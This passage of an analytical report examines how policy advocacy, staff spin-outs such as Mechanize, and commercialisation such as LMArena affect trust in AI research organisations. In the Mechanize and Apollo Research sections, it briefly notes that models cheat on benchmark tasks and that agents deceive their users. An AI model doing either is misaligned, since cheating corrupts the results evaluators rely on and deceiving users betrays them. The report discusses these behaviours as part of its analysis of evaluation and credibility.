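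Epoch AI's staff can still post about politics, though. Alabrese and colleagues found that 44% of almost 98,000 American academics on Twitter had taken a position on at least one of five charged issues, such as abortion or immigration, between 2016 and 2022. If Epoch AI's researchers do the same, its rule forbids recommendations that may do little harm to trust while allowing posts that probably do more. But the experiment measured only how people saw the academics and their work, and readers might not hold one researcher's posts against a whole organisation.

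### Organisations that recommend policies

The experiments on policy recommendations all used an individual scientist, and those on organisations all used journals that had taken sides in an election. None tested an organisation that makes policy recommendations, which is the case Epoch AI's rule covers.

| | Recommends a policy | Supports a candidate or party |
|---|---|---|
| **An individual researcher** | Usually little or no loss, with exceptions for some unpopular proposals | A loss that grows with the strength of the views, mostly among the other side |
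| **An organisation** | No result from these experiments | A large loss for *Nature* among the other side, and a smaller one for science in general |

Pielke thinks institutions have more to lose than individuals, because their authority comes from serving the whole public. He says that in 2006 he asked Frank Press, who led the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s, why the academy had never studied President Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles. Press answered that roughly 60% of the academy's members had signed a petition against the plan, so politicians would have dismissed even a balanced report.

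This is one man's recollection, two decades later, of how he expected politicians to react. But it involves officials, who matter more to Epoch AI than the average voter does, and it shows how personal opinions can cause problems for an institution that, like the academy, has taken no position itself. A petition signed by most of Epoch AI's staff could have the same effect, even if every signature were marked as personal.

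The loss of trust may also depend on what an organisation has led people to expect. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, who told some people that climate scientists mostly aim to inform and others that they mostly aim to persuade. A persuasive message lowered trust among people who expected information and raised it among those who expected persuasion. Similarly, Zhang found that Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement by *Nature* very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in the journal as those who were sure it had made one.

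So Epoch AI would probably lose more trust by making a recommendation now than it would have before it publicly promised not to make any. AVERI, which said from the start that it would campaign for audits, may lose very little trust by doing so. If AVERI keeps everyone's trust, that won't show that Epoch AI could take positions without losing trust.

An organisation that keeps quiet about policy can still lose trust. In another part of their study, Alabrese and colleagues compared economists who had shared politically charged research with others who had shared research on neutral subjects. Republicans found the economists less credible when the research supported conclusions they disliked, even before seeing any sign of the economists' own politics. A forecast of rapid AI progress could likewise annoy people who think the technology is overhyped, even without a policy recommendation.

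### Officials, journalists and companies

Most participants in these experiments were ordinary adults who had just read about a researcher they would not hear of again, or a journal they may never have read. Epoch AI, METR and AVERI mostly deal with people who use evidence about AI at work and may follow the same organisation for years.

Alabrese and colleagues tested one professional audience, 135 journalists from several countries. The journalists rated Republican academics 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include their opinion pieces in a newsletter. The penalties for Democratic academics were too small to distinguish from zero, probably because many of the journalists were liberal. Conservative journalists were biased in the other direction. Journalists choose and check sources for a living, but a source's politics evidently still affected their judgment.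 They were reacting to party politics, though, and might care much less about an opinion on compute thresholds.

Officials hear from lobbyists all the time, so a research group with a recommendation may seem normal to them. But a technical proposal can become associated with a political party. President Trump revoked the Biden order that contained a compute threshold, so a researcher who recommends a similar one might look partisan without meaning to.

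An evaluator that takes positions could lose access to developers without losing credibility, and a survey about trust would not measure that loss. For example, Anthropic might believe everything an evaluator publishes but still hesitate to give it access if the evaluator were campaigning for a law Anthropic opposed.

The damage could shrink or grow over time. People may forget a recommendation within a week, or they may hear about it again whenever an opponent wants to discredit the organisation. Neither Zhang nor Syropoulos and colleagues could say how long the effects would last.

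Time also lets people check whether a source was right. Alabrese and colleagues cite a model by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro in which a source that contradicts its audience loses more credibility when the audience can't easily verify the source's quality later. If people behave this way, Epoch AI risks fairly little credibility with its forecasts, because anyone can compare a forecast for 2027 with what happened in 2027. METR risks more with its assessment of Anthropic, because readers may never see the redacted evidence. METR therefore has a better reason than Epoch AI to avoid recommending policies, although Epoch AI has the stricter rule.

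If Epoch AI made a single recommendation on an obscure subject like compute thresholds, readers in general would probably lose little trust in it. Developers could lose much more, as could officials who wanted a different threshold. A long campaign, or one that became associated with a political party, would be riskier still.

### What a better experiment would test

A more useful experiment would recruit legislative staff, regulators and journalists who cover AI, and measure how much they believe a finding rather than how much they trust its source.

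Suppose an official guesses that 100 models will exceed a threshold by 2030, reads a forecast of 200 and changes the guess to 160. The official has moved 60% of the way to the forecast:

(160 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.6.

If officials move 60% of the way toward the forecast on average when it comes alone, but only 45% when it comes with a recommendation, the recommendation has reduced the forecast's effect by a quarter.

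The experimenters would randomly give each person one of four versions of the same forecast:

- the forecast alone
- the forecast with a promise that the organisation never recommends policies
- the forecast with a recommendation to raise the threshold
- the forecast with a recommendation to lower it

They would ask beforehand which policy each person preferred. If both recommendations reduced belief among everyone, people would be objecting to researchers making recommendations at all. If each reduced belief only among its opponents, people would be objecting to the particular policy. The second version would show whether a public promise of neutrality, like Epoch AI's, increases belief more than not mentioning policy does.

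Finding enough officials would be difficult. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, requires about 390 people per version, or nearly 1,600 in total. With 50 officials per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. It would detect a loss of trust as large as the one *Nature* suffered among Trump supporters, but would probably miss one the size of Wilson's after he recommended compulsory flu shots. Asking each official to judge several forecasts would help, though some would guess the experiment's purpose.

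Choosing an organisation for the experiment is also difficult, because an invented one has no reputation to lose and a real one can't honestly recommend both raising and lowering the same threshold. However, two researchers at a real organisation who disagree could each sign a personal recommendation, which Epoch AI's rule already allows. The experiment would then show whether officials trust the organisation's data less because of a researcher's opinion.

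Reputations build up over years, so researchers could survey the same officials, journalists and developers' staff every year about how much they rely on each of several organisations, and see how the answers change when an organisation starts or stops recommending policies. Other events would also affect the answers, so the surveys would be weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment. But they could detect slow damage that an experiment lasting a few minutes would miss, including a developer's decision to stop sharing information.

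## Companies founded by staff and research projects that become companies

Epoch AI's third boundary is that it is not a company incubator, but its staff may still leave to start companies. A spin-out is an organisation founded by people leaving an existing one, often to use what they learned there. A spin-out can damage trust in a nonprofit's research even after the founders have gone, because readers wonder what the founders were already planning when they wrote that research.

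### Mechanize

On April 17, 2025, *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) introduced a company that aimed to "enable the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible. All three founders came from Epoch AI, where Tamay Besiroglu was co-founder and associate director. Mechanize would build simulated workplaces where AI agents could practise long, messy tasks, such as coordinating with colleagues or changing plans after an interruption. The founders called the potential market "absurdly large", since American workers together earn about $18 trillion a year.

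Accounts differ on how many people left. News reports name the three founders, while Epoch AI wrote in June that Besiroglu "and three other employees" had gone to create Mechanize. Both can be right if a fourth person joined without being a founder. The best count is therefore four departures, which is a lot for an organisation with about 20 full-time staff.

*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Matthew Barnett had already left Epoch AI, but that Besiroglu and Ege Erdil would stay for "another month or so". During those weeks, Besiroglu was Epoch AI's associate director while also publicly a founder of a company whose likely customers were the developers that Epoch AI measures.

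Mechanize's investors included Nat Friedman, who had paid for the pilot version of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, which was a likely customer for Mechanize.

### What the critics objected to

Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, called Besiroglu a traitor. Other critics were more measured and had several separate complaints.

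Some objected that much of Epoch AI's money came from donors worried about AI, and that it had paid for the training and reputations of staff who now wanted to speed AI up. Barnett replied that Mechanize had its own funding, that nobody had diverted money meant for slowing AI down, and that as far as he knew, the grant that supported him did not specify that purpose.

This is a good answer to the charge of misusing a grant. It doesn't answer a donor who would have funded someone else had they known what the staff would do next. But the donors paid for research, and Epoch AI delivered it. Some critics expected the episode to make fundraising harder, yet Coefficient Giving made its $22.7 million grant a year and a half later.

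Critics also complained that Epoch AI's past findings now looked self-serving. In March 2025, Erdil and Barnett argued in Epoch AI's newsletter that most of the economic value of AI would come from automating ordinary work, not research. Four weeks later, they announced a company based on the same idea.

Mechanize's founders may simply have acted on what they believed, which would be a sign of sincerity. But people who are about to sell something can also become too confident that others will want it. A commenter in *casebash's shortform*, a forum thread, argued that money can distort people's judgement while they believe they decided for other reasons, but didn't claim to know that this had happened at Mechanize.

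Readers can still check the newsletter's argument because its authors published their reasoning. But readers can't tell whether the authors were already planning the company, since the announcement doesn't give the date when planning began. If the authors were already planning it, they should have disclosed that in the article.

Critics also blamed Epoch AI's neutrality, because an organisation that hires people regardless of whether they want faster AI progress will sometimes train people who go on to speed it up. Some wanted it to choose its staff more carefully. An Epoch AI employee replied that a forecasting group made up only of safety advocates would be an intellectual bubble.

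The employee had the better argument, at least for an organisation whose main product is forecasts. One of Mechanize's founders thought that AI with broadly human abilities was 30 or 40 years away, much further off than many people worried about AI expected. A group that screened out people with such views would make its forecasts look more certain than they were. Epoch AI's donors can reasonably decide not to fund this range of views, but they can't expect to get it without some departures they dislike.

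Epoch AI publicly wished the founders well, which some critics took as approval. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, said he personally supported faster AI development but that his colleagues held a range of views. Epoch AI could hardly have denounced the company's purpose and remained neutral on AI progress, though it could have stayed silent.

### Whether Mechanize used Epoch AI's work

Barnett said that Mechanize did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his previous jobs. Critics pointed out that "meaningful" left room for some use, and a plan can change. Epoch AI's June statement doesn't mention selling anything to Mechanize. Nobody has shown that the founders took private material with them.

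However, the two organisations had worked on similar subjects. According to the same statement, Epoch AI had run pilot projects on benchmarks for software engineering and remote work. Mechanize set out to automate remote work, among other things, and started with software. Someone who has run such a pilot knows which tasks are too easy, which are hard to grade and where models tend to cheat, and can use that knowledge without copying any files.

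Epoch AI also publishes most of its data for anyone to use, including companies, so the public databases gave Mechanize no special advantage. Its founders did have their experience, their contacts and a reputation from helping to build a trusted research group. Those were probably worth more to investors than any dataset, and no contract could have made the founders give them up.

### From Epoch AI to Google DeepMind

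Mechanize soon concentrated on programming, where a computer can grade much of the work. Its job advertisement *Junior Software Engineer* told applicants they would make training environments "to sell to the leading AI labs". Leong, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the focus on programming was even more irresponsible than the original plan. The worry is that AI that can write software can also help build better AI. A defender of the company replied that this feedback loop was unlikely to run away, so automating software engineering would not bring extremely large gains.

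In April 2026, Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. In August, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reported that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology. The licence would be non-exclusive, so Mechanize could keep selling the technology to Google's competitors. Google wanted the recruits to evaluate and develop its models.

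Google completed the deal, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a Business Insider report. Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, more than ten Mechanize engineers had reportedly moved there too, and Mechanize had a new chief executive. The article didn't give a final price.

The critics were therefore right about the direction of the founders' work, since a co-founder of Epoch AI now helps a developer improve its models. It is much harder to say how much this will speed up AI progress. Many companies sell training environments, and Google would have bought more from them if Mechanize had never existed. But Google discussed paying $1.5 billion, which suggests that it couldn't easily have gotten the same thing from another company.

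The deal also gave Epoch AI a new personal tie to a developer. Epoch AI tests Google's models, and some of its testers may be Besiroglu's former colleagues. The tie is fairly weak because he left Epoch AI more than a year before joining Google, but Epoch AI could disclose it in a sentence whenever it publishes a score for a Google model.

### Why Apollo Research drew less criticism

Marius Hobbhahn, another co-founder of Epoch AI, had left in 2023, before Besiroglu, to start Apollo Research, and his departure caused no comparable outcry. Like Besiroglu, he took his experience, contacts and reputation to a new organisation in a neighbouring field.

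The obvious difference is that Apollo Research wanted to make AI safer, as did many of Epoch AI's donors. Someone who favoured faster progress could have made the same complaints about Hobbhahn that others made about Mechanize. A researcher who hopes to start a safety organisation has a reason to find that AI is dangerous, just as one who hopes to sell automation has a reason to find it valuable.

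This suggests that many people objected to Mechanize's purpose more than to staff leaving to found it. A donor or campaigner can reasonably object on those grounds. But if Epoch AI adopted a rule that allowed Apollo Research and forbade Mechanize, it would be taking a side on whether AI should progress faster.

Other differences between the two departures weaken the comparison. Apollo Research began as a nonprofit project, so Hobbhahn had no shares that might make him rich. Four people left for Mechanize instead of one, and its founders announced it three months after the FrontierMath affair, when many people already distrusted Epoch AI's links with developers.

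The difference in legal form disappeared when Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. Under Delaware law, which most American companies of this kind use, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit named in the charter. Such a company can still distribute profits and sell itself. Normally only its shareholders can sue to enforce the public purpose, so a member of the public who thought Apollo Research had been too lenient with a developer could not sue.

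Apollo Research's monitoring software checks what an AI agent is doing and alerts people to dangerous or forbidden actions. Each time Apollo Research finds that agents deceive their users, it also gives companies a reason to buy a monitor, so the product gives it a financial interest in alarming findings. Its paid evaluations create the opposite interest, because it hopes developers will hire it again. Readers can't assume that the two interests cancel out, because one may be much stronger than the other in a particular report.

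A rule that allowed staff to leave only for nonprofits would not have prevented this. Hobbhahn would have complied with it in 2023, and Apollo Research would still have become a company less than three years later.

### Tolerating spin-outs and incubating them

An organisation tolerates a spin-out when it lets staff leave on ordinary terms and keeps no stake in what they do next. It incubates a spin-out when it helps the new company, for example with money or staff time, usually in return for shares.

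Shares in the company matter most for credibility. Suppose Epoch AI had helped to start Mechanize in return for 2% of the company. At the April 2026 valuation, that stake would have been worth $10 million, about twice what Epoch AI spent in 2025. Epoch AI publishes research on spending on training environments, and it would have profited if developers spent more on them. It could have put the money to good use, but all its optimistic forecasts about automation would have looked like attempts to promote the company.

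Shared staff and offices cause a different problem. A researcher who spends half the week at a startup will hear about the nonprofit's unpublished results and may accidentally pass them on. The nonprofit may also end up paying for some of the startup's work. Besiroglu and Erdil's final month at Epoch AI carried some of these risks, though it is unclear what they worked on then.

Ai2, which trains the Olmo models, deliberately took the opposite approach to Epoch AI. It ran an incubator in Seattle that gave founders money, workspace and help from AI researchers, and took shares in their companies. One early Ai2 spin-out, Xnor.ai, made AI models small enough to run on phones and cameras. Apple bought Xnor.ai in 2020 for a reported $200 million, and its co-founder Ali Farhadi returned to Ai2 as chief executive in 2023.

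An incubator suits Ai2 better than it would suit Epoch AI. Ai2 exists to build useful AI, and a company that puts its research into millions of devices serves that purpose. Researchers may also be more willing to work for a charity if it can later help them start a company. An incubator damages Ai2's credibility less than it would damage Epoch AI's, because few people rely on Ai2 for a neutral forecast of how valuable AI companies will become. Even so, the incubator became independent of Ai2 in 2022, with its own investment funds.

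### Selling research at a fair price

Epoch AI may let departing staff make money from work they did there in return for "a fair price". The price matters legally as well as morally, because US law limits how much a charity may benefit private people.

A 501(c)(3) charity must serve public interests, and none of its net earnings may go to insiders. It can sell to a company, including one that a former employee owns, if it gets fair value. If it sells too cheaply to an insider, the IRS can treat the difference as an excess benefit. Insiders include anyone who had substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years, so a director can't avoid the rule by resigning just before a sale. A company also counts as an insider if insiders hold more than 35% of its votes.

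Suppose a charity sells rights worth $2 million in an unpublished benchmark to a departing director's company for $500,000. The excess benefit is $1.5 million. The buyer owes a 25% tax on that amount, or $375,000, and must also pay the charity the $1.5 million with interest. If the buyer doesn't pay the charity in time, it owes a further 200% tax, or $3 million. Charity managers who knowingly approved the deal can also owe a smaller tax.

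A charity can protect itself by having board members without a conflict of interest compare the price with similar sales, approve the deal, and write down their reasons at the time. The tax authority then has to produce evidence that the price was wrong.

Epoch AI would have difficulty finding similar sales. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain reported, 500 unpublished tasks might be worth $100,000 to $1 million, and several times more with exclusive rights. An honest board could pick a figure near the bottom of that range and later look foolish or corrupt if a developer paid a large sum for the company.

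Epoch AI could avoid most of this difficulty by publishing the work before anyone leaves, or by selling it on the same terms to every buyer, as it already does with the verifiers for its open mathematical problems. Neither approach would satisfy donors who object to any use of the work to speed up AI, because a fair price compensates the charity without limiting what the buyer does.

### What employment rules can prevent

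Employment contracts and staff policies can address some of the other problems. None of the measures below would have stopped Besiroglu from founding Mechanize, but several would have made it easier for readers to trust the work he did before he left.

| Tool | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | A sudden gap in the work, with nobody ready to take over | Use of what the person has learned |
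| Ownership clause | Removal of unpublished problems, data or code | Use of published work, or new tasks based on experience |
| Limits on outside work | Building a company with the charity's time and equipment | Planning one in the evenings |
| Disclosure of planned ventures | Research on a founder's future market without colleagues or readers knowing | Plans that staff hide, or don't yet recognise as plans |

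Notice periods can do harm if the organisation doesn't also change what the person works on. A longer notice period would have kept Besiroglu and Erdil at Epoch AI longer while they had a company to promote. Someone in that position can usefully hand over projects and train a replacement, but shouldn't evaluate a likely customer or edit forecasts about the new company's market.

The law also limits what a contract can do. California, where Mechanize is based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor or starting one. It also lets employees keep inventions they make on their own time with their own equipment, unless those inventions relate to the employer's business or result from their work for it. An ownership clause could therefore protect a file of unpublished FrontierMath problems, but not the general skill of writing hard problems.

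Disclosing staff plans to start companies would do the most for a nonprofit's credibility. It is hard to tell when an idea has become a plan, since many researchers think about starting a company and never do. A workable rule would require staff to tell a manager once they have asked an investor for money, tried to recruit a colleague or registered a company. The manager could then move them off related research or add a note about their plans to whatever they publish.

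Staff will disclose their plans only if they don't expect to be punished. If Epoch AI dismissed the first person who admitted to planning a startup, the next one would keep quiet until the announcement. Epoch AI's relaxed attitude to departures helps, because employees who expect good wishes have less reason to hide their plans.

### LMArena's change from research project to company

Sometimes the measurement project itself becomes a company. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor to the website asks a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns millions of votes into scores. If one model scores a and another scores b, the chance that a visitor prefers the first is

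1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the votes. Developers soon began to advertise their positions on the leaderboard.

The team formed a company, LMArena, in April 2025, the same month that Mechanize was founded. In May it raised $100 million at a valuation of about $600 million. The University of California's investment office led the round with Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that has also invested in OpenAI. LMArena started selling evaluations to developers and other businesses in September. In January 2026, it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and soon afterwards it shortened its name to Arena.

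LMArena had barely announced the company when Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of how the rankings worked. They examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025, and argued that the system favoured a few large developers:

- **Private testing.** Meta tested 27 private variants in the months before it released Llama 4. A developer could publish the best result and leave out the rest.
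- **Unequal data.** Google received an estimated 19.2% of all the data from the site and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with openly available weights shared 29.7%.
- **Training on the data.** In an experiment, adding data from the site to a model's training mix raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Private testing can raise a score through luck alone. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good variants, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. New votes after release would gradually remove this error, but not the benefit of choosing the variant that best suits the voters' tastes, such as a fondness for long, cheerful answers.

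Meta had already shown how misleading the second kind of selection can be. In April 2025 it advertised that an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, ranked second on the leaderboard. The version it released to the public ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta had not met its expectations.

LMArena disputed much of the study. It replied that its policy on testing before release was public, that every developer could test models this way, and that some developers choosing to submit more models did not make the treatment unfair. It also said the study understated the share of open models, and that a gain on ArenaHard was not a gain on the live leaderboard. The last point is correct, because an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, while people judge them on the website.

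The reply is less convincing about private testing. A small laboratory may have the same right as Meta to submit 27 variants, but it probably can't afford to make that many. And even people who had read the policy couldn't tell from the leaderboard how many variants had been tested to get each score. LMArena could have fixed this by publishing the number of private variants beside each score.

Singh and several co-authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the developers they thought the system favoured. Their main figures came largely from the site's own records, so this conflict of interest is more a reason to check their interpretation than to doubt the numbers.

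Nearly everything the study covers happened before LMArena became a company, although it is often useful to people who think commercialisation corrupts measurement. An academic project created the unequal treatment, probably because it needed the large developers to supply models and pay for running them. Becoming a company may make the problem harder to solve. A university project that annoyed Google by restricting private tests would have risked losing access to new models. A company would also risk losing a paying customer, and its investors expect it to grow.

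When staff left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, Epoch's databases and benchmarks stayed with people who owned no part of the new company. LMArena's leaderboard, by contrast, became part of the company. Users who dislike the change can't keep using the old nonprofit version, and a competitor would have to attract millions of voters to replace the leaderboard.

### What happens when university scientists commercialise

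For decades, universities have let their scientists start companies, and researchers have studied the effects, mostly in American biology and medicine. The evidence generally shows that scientists who commercialise their work publish as much as before or more, but share less and choose different topics.

David Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 life scientists for *Participation of Life-Science Faculty in Research Relationships with Industry* (1996). Of those with industry funding, 14.5% said their university research had produced trade secrets, compared with 4.7% of those without it. Scientists with industry funding were also more likely to have considered commercial prospects when they chose a topic (35% against 14%). They published more on average, but those who got more than two-thirds of their funding from industry published less than those who got a smaller share.

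The same group looked at secrecy more directly in *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (1997). About a fifth of the scientists had delayed publishing a result by more than six months in the previous three years. The odds were roughly three times as high for those commercialising their research. Some had good reasons, such as needing time to apply for a patent, because publishing first can make a patent impossible.

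Surveys can't show that business caused these differences, because the scientists who attract companies may be unusual to begin with. *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality, and Direction of (Public) Research Output* (Azoulay, Ding and Stuart, 2009) partly addresses this problem by following 3,862 life scientists over their careers and adjusting for what each had done before patenting. Those who patented went on to publish somewhat more, with no loss of quality, but their work moved towards questions of commercial interest.

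Patenting takes much less time than running a company. *Commercializing Science* (Toole and Czarnitzki, 2010) found that biomedical researchers produced less academic research while they were starting or working for companies. It is therefore reasonable to fear that startups drain talent from public research, at least when researchers put serious time into them. The concern is stronger for Epoch AI because staff who found companies usually leave entirely, while many professors keep their university posts.

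Secrecy would also do more damage in AI than in biology. A paper on a protein is still useful if it appears six months late, but several new generations of AI models can come out in that time. If an Epoch AI researcher held back data on training methods until a startup was ready, the data might no longer be useful by the time they published it.

The change in topics is the hardest effect for outsiders to notice, because each paper can be accurate even if the choice of subjects is skewed. A researcher who hopes to sell training environments may write several good articles about automating office work and never study who would lose their job. Epoch AI could guard against this by having people with no plans to leave choose the research agenda, and by publishing a list of the projects it rejected.
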